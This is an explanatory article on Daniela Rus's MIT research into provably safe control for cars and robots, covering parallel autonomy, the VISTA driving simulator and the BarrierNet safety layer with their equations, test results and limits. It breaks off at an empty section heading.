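# Daniela Rus's research on provably safe control for autonomous vehicles and robots

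## 2015 to 2018: Toyota's funding and a car that corrects its driver

Daniela Rus is a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she runs the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). The BBVA Foundation lists soft robots, human-robot interfaces and generative AI for self-driving vehicles among her research subjects, and a MacArthur Fellowship among her honours. Since 2015 she and her co-authors have tried to let machine-learning software steer cars and robots without breaking stated safety limits. The work began with funding from Toyota and with cars that had a human driver.

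A controller is the software that turns what a machine senses into commands such as steering and braking. Engineers can write one by hand, starting from the equations that describe how a car moves. A learned controller is a neural network trained on data, such as hours of recorded driving. Learned controllers cope well with camera images, which are very hard to handle with hand-written rules, but their behaviour is hard to predict on roads unlike those in their training data.

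Engineers can argue that a controller is safe by using a test record or a safety guarantee. A test record comes from driving the car many times and counting the crashes. A safety guarantee is a theorem that the machine never breaks a stated limit as long as listed assumptions hold. For example, a theorem might show that a car always stops short of an obstacle if its sensors are accurate to ten centimetres and its brakes deliver a certain force. The theorem covers every situation that meets those assumptions, including ones nobody thought to test, but it no longer applies if the brakes are wet and deliver less force. A road test can include wet brakes, but its results support conclusions only about conditions like those tested.

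### The Toyota center and the case for parallel autonomy

In September 2015 Toyota committed about $50 million over five years to research centers at MIT and Stanford, according to the Toyota-CSAIL Joint Research Center's *Toyota Establishes Collaborative Research Centers with MIT and Stanford* (2015). MIT's share was $25 million, and Rus led the MIT center. The announcement, MIT News' *CSAIL joins with Toyota on $25 million research center for autonomous cars*, gave the goal as fewer traffic casualties and perhaps "a vehicle incapable of getting into an accident". No controller could literally guarantee that, since another driver can always hit a parked car. In an interview with Beyer (2016), in *The autonomous car as a driving partner*, Rus spoke more carefully of a car that would "never be responsible for a collision", which is at least the kind of claim one could hope to prove.

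Rus's approach was parallel autonomy, in which a person drives while the car's software monitors the driving and intervenes only to prevent danger. She compared it to anti-lock brakes. If a driver turning left misjudges the speed of an oncoming car, the software corrects the mistake and the driver keeps driving. The usual alternatives were a car that always drives itself and a car that drives itself until it encounters a difficult situation, then returns control to the person.

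The case against handing control back to the driver is that people are good at active control but bad at monitoring, as Naser, Dorhout and colleagues, including Rus, pointed out in *A Parallel Autonomy Research Platform* (2017). Once an automated system works fairly reliably, its user begins to trust that it always will. They cited a fatal Tesla crash, which they attributed to a complacent driver. A car in which the person never stops driving avoids the handover. Its software can also do nothing when it is unsure, which a driverless car's cannot, and the car should then be no worse off than with the human alone.

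That last step holds only if the software reliably measures its own uncertainty, because a confident but mistaken swerve leaves the driver worse off. Drivers might also grow careless once they know the system will correct their errors, a milder form of the complacency problem. Naser and colleagues left user studies to future work.

Rus had practical reasons too. "We think people love driving," she told Boston.com in *Toyota and MIT partner to create smarter cars*. She added that full self-driving was "simply not solved" outside slow, uncomplicated settings such as the Singapore gardens where MIT had run driverless golf carts. MIT News reported that she had described parallel autonomy to Wired as an intermediate step until the technology for full autonomy was ready.

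### How the minimal-intervention controller works

The main technical result of these years is a controller that follows the driver's commands as closely as it can while keeping the car out of collisions. Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, including Rus, presented it at a robotics conference in 2017 in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*. The same five authors extended it in a journal article, *Safe nonlinear trajectory generation for parallel autonomy with a dynamic vehicle model* (2017). The controller is defined entirely by explicit equations rather than learned from data, which is why the researchers could make claims about guarantees.

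Ten times a second, the software reads the driver's steering and pedal inputs and the car's state, which includes its position, heading, speed and steering angle. It also predicts where nearby vehicles will be. Then it searches for the best sequence of 50 future steering and acceleration commands. The first ten are a tenth of a second apart and the other forty are a fifth of a second apart, so the plan reaches about nine seconds ahead. The car carries out only the first command, and the software plans again from scratch. Engineers call this technique model predictive control.

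"Best" means lowest cost, and the cost at each planned moment has two parts:

J = β · w · J_driver + (1 − w) · J_path

The first part measures departure from the driver's wishes. With the weights in the journal article it comes to

J_driver = (a − a_h)² + 2(δ − δ_h)²

where a and δ are the planned acceleration and steering angle, and a_h and δ_h are what the driver is asking for right now. The second part, J_path, penalises harsh commands, fast turning and distance from the centre of the lane, and it rewards progress along the road. The weight w starts at 1 and decays exponentially, falling to 0.1 after half a second, while β is a constant set at 500. So the driver's command dominates the near future and ordinary good driving takes over further out; on these numbers the two weights cross at about 1.35 seconds. The reason for the decay is that the software has no forecast of what the driver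 intends. It assumes that the driver will hold the present command, and it relies on that assumption less and less the further ahead it plans. J_path also produces small early nudges, which the authors preferred to a sudden grab at the wheel.

The software treats safety as a set of constraints that it cannot trade against its other goals. The car's sideways distance from the lane centre, with an allowance for its width and angle, must stay between the left and right road boundaries. To avoid other road users, the software draws an ellipse around each one's predicted position and enlarges it as the prediction reaches further ahead and becomes less certain. It covers its own car with four discs and requires every disc to stay clear of every ellipse. The size of the ellipses also depends on the probability of collision that the designer chooses to accept. That threshold applies to each vehicle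 at each planned moment, so the permitted risk adds up over a journey. Further constraints limit speed, steering and cornering.

All tests of this controller were simulations in which a person operated a physical steering wheel and pedals. Schwarting and colleagues first ran 50 randomly generated left turns across traffic, with deliberately unsafe driving that would otherwise have ended in crashes, and there were no collisions. The journal article reported 100 scenarios, again without a collision. That is a good record, but zero failures in 100 runs is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% in scenarios of that kind.

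The article also reports how much the software interfered, as a percentage of the full range of steering and acceleration. With an aggressive driver, who tried to pull out in front of passing cars and ram the vehicle ahead, intervention averaged 23% and peaked at 71%. With a calm driver on the same route, it averaged 3% and never passed 16%. These two drives illustrate the intended pattern but show little about drivers in general.

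A second set of simulations put the car on a snowy race track with no moving traffic, using a more detailed model that included tyre slip and the shift of weight between front and rear wheels. The software braked for a sharp bend that the driver would have missed, and swerved around an obstacle that appeared suddenly. When the researchers added moving vehicles, the solver sometimes found no plan, and they did not use the detailed model in such cases.

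### What the guarantee assumes

Schwarting and colleagues guarantee that the method avoids collisions and keeps the car on the road up to the planning horizon if the solver finds a solution and the software knows the road, the obstacles and the likely motion of other vehicles well enough. Any plan that satisfies the constraints is safe under the model by construction, so the guarantee depends mostly on whether those two conditions hold.

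The assumptions about other drivers are strong. In the version the researchers tested, every other vehicle is assumed to follow its lane on average, with errors that form a bell curve around its expected position. The spread is capped, mainly sideways, because cars usually stay in their lanes. The vehicles' errors are independent of one another, and the predictions are fixed before planning starts, so the model ignores how other drivers might react to the car. A driver who suddenly crosses the centre line can end up outside the ellipse, where the guarantee does not cover a collision. The method can use better predictions from another system, but the researchers did not supply one. They also treated the car's own position and motion as exactly known.

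The condition about the solver differs from the others because it concerns the method itself. Finding a safe nine-second plan now does not ensure that a safe plan will exist at the next round. Control theorists call such a guarantee recursive feasibility, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not established it. They also acknowledged that the solver has no firm limit on its running time. The missing guarantee may seldom matter in town, where a car on a dry road can stop in far less than nine seconds. But they also left open what the car should do when the solver finds no plan, which is most likely when the car has little room to maneuver. A year later, in a review of the field, Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and Rus (2018) still listed verification and guaranteed performance among the unsolved problems of autonomous driving.

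### From the simulator to a Prius

The group's real car was a 2015 Toyota Prius V. Naser and colleagues reverse-engineered its electronics and spliced into the cables between the pedals, steering column and gear lever and the car's own computers. Their software could then read what the driver was doing and, when necessary, replace the driver's signals with false sensor signals. They also added four laser scanners and an independent circuit that cut power to the interface and returned the car to manual driving if anything stopped responding.

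This car used a simpler rule than the minimal-intervention controller. The software kept a virtual bumper, a zone along the planned path that grew with speed, and an obstacle inside the zone lowered the maximum safe speed. If the driver exceeded that speed or turned the wheel too far from the recommended angle, the software took over until the car was back within limits. This worked on closed tracks, though there was a delay of about half a second before the brakes slowed the car, and the published speed trace shows it moving only at a jogging pace. *Self-driving car angels protect you from yourself* (Kirkpatrick, 2017) repeats Wired's account of a staged demonstration in a parking lot, in which a man stepped in front of the Prius and the car stopped even though the driver kept pressing the accelerator.

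Amini, Paull and colleagues (2018) later used the same car to test steering limits that a neural network had learned from driving data. *Learning Steering Bounds for Parallel Autonomous Systems* describes how they trained the network on about seven hours of driving, mostly around Boston. From a single camera image, the network estimates how likely a human driver would be to choose each of 15 ranges of steering angle. Several choices may be likely at a junction, so the software fits a separate bell curve to each and treats the angles near each peak as acceptable. If the driver steers outside these bounds, the software sets the wheel halfway between the driver's angle and the nearest acceptable one. In offline tests, human steering fell outside even very narrow bounds by only about 2 degrees on average.

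The researchers then tested the Prius at about 25 miles per hour on a two-kilometre track with cracked tarmac and no lane markings. A driver either steered properly or tried something dangerous, such as leaving the road, ten times at each of ten places. The software correctly left the driver alone 97% of the time when the steering was safe and intervened 91% of the time when it was dangerous, for an overall accuracy of 94%. At the worst spot it caught six dangerous attempts in ten. The researchers traced most of the errors to tight turns.

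Unlike the 2017 controller's results, these came from a real car, but no theorem supports them. The bounds describe what people usually do in similar-looking places, which can differ from what is safe. When the system intervenes, it corrects the steering only halfway, so the steering is still outside the bounds at that moment. Rus's group later tried to build the constraints into the network itself with BarrierNet. Toyota's research money also supported VISTA, a simulator for training such networks.

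### Toyota's own Guardian

Toyota Research Institute, Toyota's own laboratory, helped pay for this work, and the CSAIL papers carry a notice that their conclusions are the authors' alone. The institute also ran a separate programme, Toyota Guardian. The two are easy to confuse because Rus called parallel autonomy a "guardian angel" and said in Control Design's *Engelberger Award winner on super powers, autonomous cars & the future* (2017) that both teams were developing it. None of the CSAIL figures above measure Guardian.

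Toyota Research Institute defined Guardian as a system that runs alongside a human driver and steps in to prevent crashes, and paired it with Chauffeur, a fully automated system using the same sensors and cameras. According to MIT Technology Review's *Toyota Tests Backseat-Driver Software That Could Take Control in Dangerous Moments*, early Guardian tests only checked whether the software could recognise hazards and detect whether the driver had noticed them. By 2019 the Toyota Research Institute (2019) was promoting a version that blends human and machine commands, modelled on a fighter jet's controls. Toyota (2022) still described Guardian as research, though closer to deployment than Chauffeur. In a later talk reported in MIT MechE's *Driving a human-machine collaboration*, the MIT professor John Leonard showed Guardian taking over from an inattentive driver and then offering control back,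 which reintroduces some of the handover that Naser and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Guardian does not appear to have gone on sale under its own name by late 2026, and Toyota has given dates only for other systems. Toyota (2026) announced that it and Waymo, the robotaxi company, would begin testing a driverless fleet in Japan in 2027. In *Toyota veut des voitures capables de presque conduire toutes seules dès 2028*, Loupia (2026) reported that a "level 2++" system for private cars was due from 2028, with guardrails limiting its AI. That system may use some of Guardian's technology. But at level 2 the car does much of the driving while a person supervises, a job that Naser and colleagues thought people do badly.

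## 2019 to 2022: VISTA, a driving simulator built from real recordings

The steering-bounds network of 2018 learned from people driving normally. When Rus's group moved on to networks that steer the car themselves, they needed data on near-crashes, which hardly ever happen in normal driving. Careful drivers stay close to the middle of the lane, so recordings rarely show the road from a car that is half off it, or how to steer back. Staging such moments is expensive and dangerous.

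The new networks did end-to-end driving, in which one network maps camera images directly to steering commands. Engineers usually train such a network by imitation learning, adjusting it until its commands match those of recorded human drivers. They can also train it in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. CARLA, a popular simulator, draws its roads with video-game graphics. But Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation* that networks they had trained only in CARLA could not drive on real roads.

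VISTA (Virtual Image Synthesis and Transformation for Autonomy) is a driving simulator that makes its scenes from recordings of real roads. Rus co-wrote the papers on both versions. Toyota Research Institute, which described VISTA as collaborative research with MIT, funded both versions together with the US National Science Foundation. The chipmaker NVIDIA also gave support.

### How VISTA turns a recording into a new view

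A person first drives down a road with a camera running. VISTA then puts a virtual car on that road and repeats the same loop many times. The network receives an image and returns a speed v and a curvature κ, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. Over a short time Δt, the simulator moves the virtual car along that arc:

change in heading: Δθ = |v · Δt| · κ

sideways shift: (1 − cos Δθ) / κ

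forward shift: sin Δθ / κ

For example, a car that travels one metre around a bend with a 20-metre radius turns by about 2.9 degrees and shifts 2.5 centimetres sideways.

The simulator replays the human's drive in the same coordinates and picks the recorded frame nearest to the virtual car. It then converts that frame into an estimate of what the camera would have shown from the virtual car's position. A neural network estimates the distance to the surface shown in each pixel. The simulator uses those distances to place the pixels in 3D space, shifts and turns the scene to match the new viewpoint, and projects it back onto a flat image. It fills any holes by interpolating between nearby pixels. It also crops the recorded 120-degree view to a narrower one, so that the virtual car can turn a little without reaching the edge of the picture. The driving network receives the new image and the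 loop starts again.

VISTA doesn't build a model of a whole city, so it needs only a few hundred gigabytes of video for thousands of kilometres of road. The drawback is that the virtual car can move only about 1.5 metres from the recorded position and turn only about 15 degrees from the recorded heading. A car usually has less than a metre of free space within its lane, so this range is enough to simulate a car leaving its lane, but not one that has taken a different street. Other traffic also behaves exactly as it did in the recording, whatever the virtual car does.

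### Trial and error, then a real road

The researchers trained their first VISTA networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and adjusts according to a reward. It starts by steering at random. It earns one point for every step it stays in its lane, and the run ends when the car is more than a metre from the recorded path. The total that the software tries to increase is

R_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

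where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In effect, this is the distance the car drives before it leaves the lane. After each run the software makes the commands that preceded long drives more likely, and the car restarts somewhere else. Training stopped once the network had driven 10 kilometres without leaving its lane. (MIT News' *System trains driverless cars in simulation before they hit the road* gives 10,000 kilometres, but the paper's figure is 10.)

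The network never received the human driver's steering commands. It still depended on the driver because VISTA measures lane departures relative to the path the driver took and assumes that path ran roughly down the middle of the lane.

The group ran the road test with the Prius from the parallel autonomy work. The test roads were rural and totalled more than three kilometres, with cracked surfaces, strong tree shadows and no clear lane markings. None of the training recordings came from that area. The researchers trained each type of network three times and tested every copy on every road at a constant 20 kilometres per hour. The network controlled only the steering, and a test driver took over whenever the car left its lane.

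The VISTA networks needed no interventions in over 10 kilometres. That distance is short enough that their true intervention rate on similar roads could still be as high as about one every 3.3 kilometres. The researchers also tried two standard ways of making CARLA training work on real roads. Networks trained with randomised weather, sunlight and colours in CARLA needed an intervention every 220 metres. Networks trained with real images added, but with steering commands only from CARLA, needed one every 700 metres.

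Amini and colleagues also started the car well to one side of the lane or pointing away from it, at 15 places along the track. They counted a recovery if the car returned to the middle of the lane within five seconds. The VISTA networks recovered more than twice as often as the best baseline. That baseline was fairly strong because it had learned by imitation from real images, with extra off-centre views and corrected steering commands added. For all the networks, recovering from a wrong heading was harder than recovering from a sideways offset.

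### VISTA 2.0: more sensors and a teacher

*VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of sensor, LiDAR and event cameras. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel as they happen, thousands of times a second, instead of taking whole pictures.

LiDAR needed a new rendering method. The points in a scan form rings around the scanner, and if the simulator only shifted them, the rings would still be centered on the scanner's original position. Some points would also be hidden behind objects from the new viewpoint. VISTA 2.0 therefore deletes the hidden points, fills in the rest of the scene with a neural network, and resamples it at the angles where the real scanner fires its lasers. For the event camera, it interpolates between frames of ordinary video and records an event wherever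 a pixel's brightness changes by more than a threshold.

The dataset totaled about three hours of driving, by day and night, in sun and rain, in towns and the country. The test car was now a Lexus.

The researchers also trained a network to imitate another controller instead of learning by trial and error. This was a privileged controller, meaning that it used the virtual car's exact position and heading, which are available in a simulator but which a real car can only estimate. It followed a simple rule, steering toward a point a little way ahead on the recorded path. VISTA starts the virtual car off-centre or at an odd angle, renders what its sensors would record, and stores that together with the privileged controller's command. The network then learns to produce the same command from the sensor data alone. Its training examples can therefore include recoveries that the human driver never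 had to make.

The event camera registers only change, so much of its output reflects the car's own movement. A network can learn to detect which way the car is already turning and repeat that turn, without using the road. To prevent this, VISTA sometimes makes the virtual car turn the wrong way while keeping the stored command correct. In road tests, the event-camera networks averaged 28 interventions when trained to imitate human driving, 18 when trained with the privileged controller, and 6.5 when trained with both the privileged controller and the wrong turns.

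### Why the network with the smaller error crashed more

Engineers can test a driving network on recorded data by showing it each frame and comparing its command with the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the network's commands change what it receives next, as they would on the road. Amini and colleagues ran both kinds of test and got opposite results. The table gives the daytime figures for both tests, along with how often each network recovered after the researchers started the car up to 2 metres off-centre or 30 degrees off its heading.

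| Sensor | Teacher | Squared error on recorded data (× 10⁻⁵) | Crash rate in VISTA | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Human | 0.64 | 0.080 | 0.27 |
| Camera | Privileged controller | 3.01 | 0.002 | 0.90 |
| LiDAR | Human | 0.92 | 0.664 | 0.16 |
| LiDAR | Privileged controller | 7.35 | 0.334 | 0.83 |
| Event camera | Human | 0.18 | 0.486 | 0.00 |
| Event camera | Privileged controller | 20.75 | 0.166 | 0.90 |

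The researchers tested three sensors in six settings. Imitating the human gave the lower error in 17 of the 18 combinations but the higher crash rate in all of them.

This is partly because imitation learning minimises exactly the error that the recorded-data test measures. The test also counts every departure from the human's command as a mistake, including harmless ones. More importantly, mistakes never add up in the test. Suppose a network steers slightly too far left. On recorded data, the next frame still comes from the middle of the lane, where the human was, but on the road it comes from slightly further left. At 20 kilometres per hour, a heading error of only one degree moves the car about 10 centimetres sideways every second. Within ten seconds the car is about a metre off-centre, where a network that has learned only from good driving has no examples to follow. The imitation networks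 typically failed this way, drifting off the road and not coming back.

The results of the road trials, which covered 45 kilometres in total, mostly matched those from simulation. With the camera and LiDAR, the networks that learned from the privileged controller did much better than the imitation networks. With the event camera, the same networks needed fewer interventions than the imitation networks but strayed further from the middle of the lane and weaved on straight roads.

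These test results don't prove any limit on what the networks will do. Nothing in VISTA prevents a network from steering the car off the road, and even at the best recovery rate, 0.90, the car failed to recover about one time in ten. The group later used VISTA to test networks with barrier functions, which constrain the commands.

### Other cars and other users

The first version of VISTA could not add traffic that was missing from its recordings. Wang, Amini and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation*, drew 3D models of cars into the re-rendered scenes and adjusted the lighting to match. They then used reinforcement learning to train networks to follow and overtake, with rewards for passing and staying in lane and penalties for getting too close. The overtaking network worked on a real car at about 15 kilometres per hour, on a track it had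 not trained on. But in simulation, the narrowest gap between the cars averaged only about 20 centimetres, too close for most passengers to accept. The car in front also followed a preset path, so these tests show little about how the network would handle a driver who speeds up while being passed.

MIT released the VISTA 2.0 code in June 2022. In Gordon (2022), *Researchers release open-source photorealistic simulator for autonomous driving*, Rus said that until then only companies had simulators with these abilities, and kept them proprietary. The University of Tartu's *Rally Estonia Challenge 2023 Results* describes a course in which 27 students trained networks on rally recordings. The organisers screened the networks in VISTA before the real-road stage.

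### Driving simulators in 2025 and 2026

Newer simulators cover much more than VISTA's narrow strip of road. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), engineers at comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, describe the weaknesses of re-rendering nearby views. Distortions grow with distance from the original camera, which typically limits the method to less than 4 metres, and reflections at night look wrong from a new angle. Worse, a network can learn to use the distortions, instead of the road, to judge how far it has strayed. This method would fail on a real road, where the images have no such distortions, so VISTA's road results suggest that its networks did not rely on it much.

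Goff and colleagues compared re-rendering with a learned world model, a network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement. Steering networks trained in either simulator passed all 24 closed-loop tests of lane keeping. A network trained by plain imitation passed 5, although it had the lowest error on recorded data. The MIT group had found the same pattern with far less data. Drivers then used the two simulator-trained networks on more than 87,000 real trips while supervising the car.

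Other simulators reconstruct a whole scene rather than one frame. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which uses NVIDIA's AlpaSim to test networks on rare events, describes how the simulator converts a recorded drive into a 3D scene, typically made of many small soft-edged blobs, and renders a new view after every move. Some of the training methods resemble those used with VISTA. *AXE* (2026) applies reinforcement learning in AlpaSim and ends a run when the car crashes or leaves the road. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot with a privileged teacher that steers the car back toward its route, and came third in NVIDIA's 2026 driving challenge.

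Their comparison also shows that scores on recorded data can be poor predictors of driving performance. A rival network, DrivoR, beat theirs by 93.7 to 88.5 on a recorded-data benchmark, but scored 0.349 in AlpaSim against their 0.907. Some of that gap must come from training, since only their network had trained in AlpaSim, though on different scenes. Recorded-data tests are cheap and safe, but Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) wrote in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* that the relation between such tests and performance on the road was understudied.

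Reconstructed scenes still break down when the virtual car goes too far from the original route, according to Waymo (2026). Its World Model generates new camera and LiDAR data instead of reconstructing recorded scenes, so it can simulate routes nobody drove and events Waymo's cars never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo's announcement shows examples but doesn't measure how accurate the generated scenes are.

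VISTA's designers used real images because training in CARLA had failed. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RAP*, argue that training does not need realistic images, because driving depends much more on road layout and traffic movement than on textures and light. They draw scenes as flat coloured shapes, which takes far less computation. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pictura*, used similar drawings to train a network on about 35 million kilometres of simulated driving, with no human recordings. In *Argus* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026), the same group connected a driving network trained on drawings to an image-recognition network already trained on over a billion images, using only 25 hours of reconstructed camera views. The combined network outscored every camera-based network they compared it with in AlpaSim. This suggests that CARLA's graphics were only part of the problem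 in 2020, and that the image networks of the time were also too weak to generalise from those graphics to real images. However, the Argus benchmarks were all simulators, whereas VISTA's networks had to steer a real car.

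## 2021 to 2023: BarrierNet, a safety layer inside the neural network

In 2021, Rus's group introduced BarrierNet, a final layer for a neural network that corrects any driving command that would break a stated safety limit. The network learns how to drive from data, and engineers write down only the limits and the equations for how the car moves.

Wei Xiao led this work. He had developed part of the underlying mathematics with Calin Belta at Boston University before joining Rus's laboratory. The consulting firm Capgemini Engineering, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Air Force's AI Accelerator paid for the driving tests. Toyota was no longer the main funder.

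### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, b(x), turns a safety limit into a number. It depends on the state x, and the machine is within the limit as long as

b(x) ≥ 0

For a car following another, b might be the gap between them minus the smallest gap the engineers accept. The states where b is at or above zero form the safe set. The aim is forward invariance, meaning that a machine that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

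It isn't enough to wait until b reaches zero and then react, because by then the car may be going too fast to stop. The method instead limits how quickly b can fall:

ḃ + p · b ≥ 0

Here ḃ is the rate at which b changes and p is a positive number, the penalty. b may fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as b does. In the worst case, b falls as fast as the condition allows, which gives b(t) = b(0) · e^(−pt). This curve approaches zero but never crosses it.

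The car's commands affect ḃ, so the condition rules out some of them. In the usual models of cars and robots, the condition is a linear constraint on the command. The software can therefore find the best permitted command by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. A computer can solve such a problem many times a second.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this method and applied it to cruise control and lane keeping. They credited an earlier paper with the first control barrier functions. Some earlier conditions required that b never fall, which would stop a car from closing even a wide gap. Ames and colleagues relaxed this requirement so that it restricts the car mostly near the limit. Their quadratic program treats safety as a hard constraint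 and the driver's preferred speed as a goal that the software can sacrifice.

The condition doesn't work directly if the command has no immediate effect on ḃ. Suppose b is the gap minus a fixed five metres. Then ḃ is the difference between the two cars' speeds, and pressing the brake changes that difference only over time. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, solved this by applying the same idea repeatedly. In the simplest form, they define a second function

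ψ = ḃ + p₁ · b

and require that ψ̇ + p₂ · ψ ≥ 0. This condition does contain the acceleration. It keeps ψ from turning negative, which in turn keeps b from turning negative. The car has to start with both b and ψ at or above zero. If it is already at the minimum gap and still closing, ψ is negative whatever the penalties, and the guarantee never begins.

### A car-following example

Suppose that a car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front:

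b = gap − 1.8 × speed

The car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the leader at 15 m/s, and the gap is 50 metres, so b = 50 − 36 = 14. The gap is changing by 15 − 20 = −5 metres per second. If the car accelerates at a, the required distance also grows by 1.8a each second. So

ḃ = −5 − 1.8a

and the safety condition becomes

−5 − 1.8a + 14p ≥ 0, or a ≤ (14p − 5) / 1.8

Both p = 1 and p = 0.2 keep b from turning negative. With p = 1, the car may accelerate at up to 5 m/s², which is more than most drivers ever use, while with p = 0.2 it must brake at 1.2 m/s² or harder.

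The difference is clearer if the leader has stopped. Suppose the car holds 20 m/s until the condition forces it to brake, and then brakes only as hard as it must. With p = 1 it starts braking 56 metres away and peaks at about 5.3 m/s². With p = 0.2 it starts 136 metres away and peaks at about 2.3 m/s². Small penalties make the driving gentle but also timid, which control engineers call conservatism, and a timid car can get stuck in traffic.

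If the stopped car comes into view only 40 metres ahead, then b = 4 and ḃ = −20 − 1.8a. With p = 1, the car must brake at 8.9 m/s² or harder, which is near the limit for good tyres on a dry road. If the car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the quadratic program has no solution, even though b is still positive.

The car could still stay within the limit. Steady braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in 25 metres, and b would stay above 2 the whole way. A penalty of 1.4 would have permitted this braking. The choice of p therefore affects whether the software can find a safe command, as well as how the drive feels.

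### Training through the safety layer

BarrierNet lets the network choose p from what its sensors detect. The earlier layers output a desired command and a positive penalty for each safety condition. The last layer then solves a quadratic program to find the nearest permitted command. For the first car-following case, ignoring the limits of the engine and brakes, it is

minimise (a − a_desired)², subject to a ≤ (14p − 5) / 1.8

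If the desired acceleration satisfies the condition, the layer passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it outputs the highest acceleration that satisfies the condition. When the layer outputs several commands, the network can also learn how to weigh a change in steering against a change in speed.

During training, software calculates how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would affect its error, then adjusts those numbers to reduce the error. It computes these effects, called gradients, through the quadratic program too. Suppose p = 0.2, so the layer outputs −1.2 m/s², but the teacher the network is imitating braked at only 0.5 m/s². Raising p by 0.1 would relax the limit by about 0.8 m/s², so training pushes p up toward 0.29, where the layer's output matches the teacher's. If the desired command is already within the limit, training adjusts that command instead.

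The alternative is a fixed filter that engineers add after training. The network trains without the filter, which then corrects its commands on the road using penalties set by hand. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design Through Control Barrier Functions* that such corrections can be short-sighted and have unpredictable long-term effects. For example, a network might keep steering toward an obstacle while the filter keeps braking, so the car stops when it could have driven around it. Yang's group, independent of Rus's, also proposed a controller with safety built into the network.

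However, a fixed filter with the same conditions gives the same safety guarantee, because the guarantee comes from the constraint, which works with any positive penalty. Training mainly makes the driving less timid. Unlike the 2017 controller, which planned about nine seconds ahead, BarrierNet picks one command at a time, so any foresight has to come from the trained layers.

### What the theorem assumes

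BarrierNet relies on a theorem that a machine stays in the safe set if it starts there and always carries out commands that satisfy the barrier conditions. The network's last layer constrains each command to satisfy them, so the guarantee holds however badly the rest of the network performs, and nobody has to analyse its internal numbers.

The theorem holds only if the model of how the machine moves is accurate. With wet brakes, for example, b can fall faster than the software calculates. The software's estimate of the state must also be correct. In the car-following example with p = 1, overestimating the gap by ten metres raises the permitted acceleration by 5.6 m/s², which can allow the car to accelerate when it should brake.

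The quadratic program must also have a solution every time. In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported that programs easily became unsolvable during training because the barrier conditions conflicted with the limits on the car's commands. They addressed this by relaxing or removing those limits during training, using a teacher whose commands satisfied every constraint, and restoring the limits afterwards. They acknowledged that an unfamiliar input could still produce a program with no solution. An extra barrier condition could fix this by keeping the car in states where solutions exist, and Xiao and Belta later worked with others on learning such conditions.

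The theorem treats time as continuous, but the software solves the program at intervals and holds each command until the next one, so the system can violate the limit in between. In the driving tests, the camera took 30 images a second, and a car at 20 m/s moves about 67 centimetres between images.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the dangers that engineers have expressed as barrier functions. A network with a barrier function only for parked cars is not guaranteed to avoid pedestrians.

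### From simulated robots to camera images

The group first tested BarrierNet in simulations of merging traffic and of robots navigating around obstacles in two and three dimensions. These were fairly easy conditions for the theorem, since the small networks received the state directly instead of having to infer it from images. The simulations let the researchers check that the penalties adapted to changing surroundings. The journal version, *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), combined these simulations with the later driving tests.

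The 2022 system worked from a single front camera. Its network estimated the car's speed, steering angle, heading and distance from the lane centre, as well as the position of any obstacle. From the estimated speed and steering angle, it derived a desired acceleration and a desired rate of turning the wheel. BarrierNet then corrected those commands. For an obstacle, the barrier function was

b = Δs² + (d − d_obs)² − r²

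where Δs is the distance along the road to the obstacle, d and d_obs are the sideways positions of the car and the obstacle, and r is the radius of a disc that covers the obstacle. So b is positive as long as the centre of the car stays outside the disc. Commands affect this b only through its second derivative, so the researchers used Xiao and Belta's version, with two penalties. Another pair of barrier functions kept the car within a set distance of the lane centre.

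The researchers trained the network in VISTA, using about two hours of recorded driving with virtual cars added. The teacher was again a privileged controller, but this one planned 20 steps ahead. This produced around 400,000 training images. The network learned to match both the teacher's commands and the true values of the speeds, positions and angles it had to estimate.

Xiao and his co-authors then ran closed-loop tests in VISTA with an obstacle in the road:

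| Network | Crash rate | Smallest gap to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Without the barrier layer | 0.53 | 0.43 m |
| With the barrier layer | 0.28 | 0.55 m |
| With the barrier layer and the true obstacle state | 0.03 | 0.61 m |

The layer prevented nearly half of the crashes, though the network it corrected drove poorly around obstacles. More than a quarter of the runs still ended in a crash, although the method is described in the paper as "safety guaranteed". The theorem guarantees that the car will stay clear of the obstacle only if the obstacle is where the network estimates it to be.

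Xiao and colleagues attributed most of the remaining crashes to errors in these estimates, and the last row of the table supports this. When they gave the layer the true obstacle state, the crash rate fell from 0.28 to 0.03. Crashes generally became more common as the estimation errors grew. Errors in the obstacle's sideways position were especially harmful, because this value roughly determines which side of the car the obstacle is on. If the network gets the side wrong, the layer can steer the car into the obstacle while satisfying the condition exactly.

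The researchers suggested two causes for the remaining 0.03. The simulated car may not have moved exactly as the layer's equations predicted, and it may have broken the limit between one command and the next. Either would violate the theorem's assumptions. The researchers did not run tests to separate the two causes.

In 1,000 lane-keeping test runs of up to 200 steps each, the version with lane constraints was much less likely to stray more than a metre from the lane centre than the version without them.

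### A Lexus in the snow

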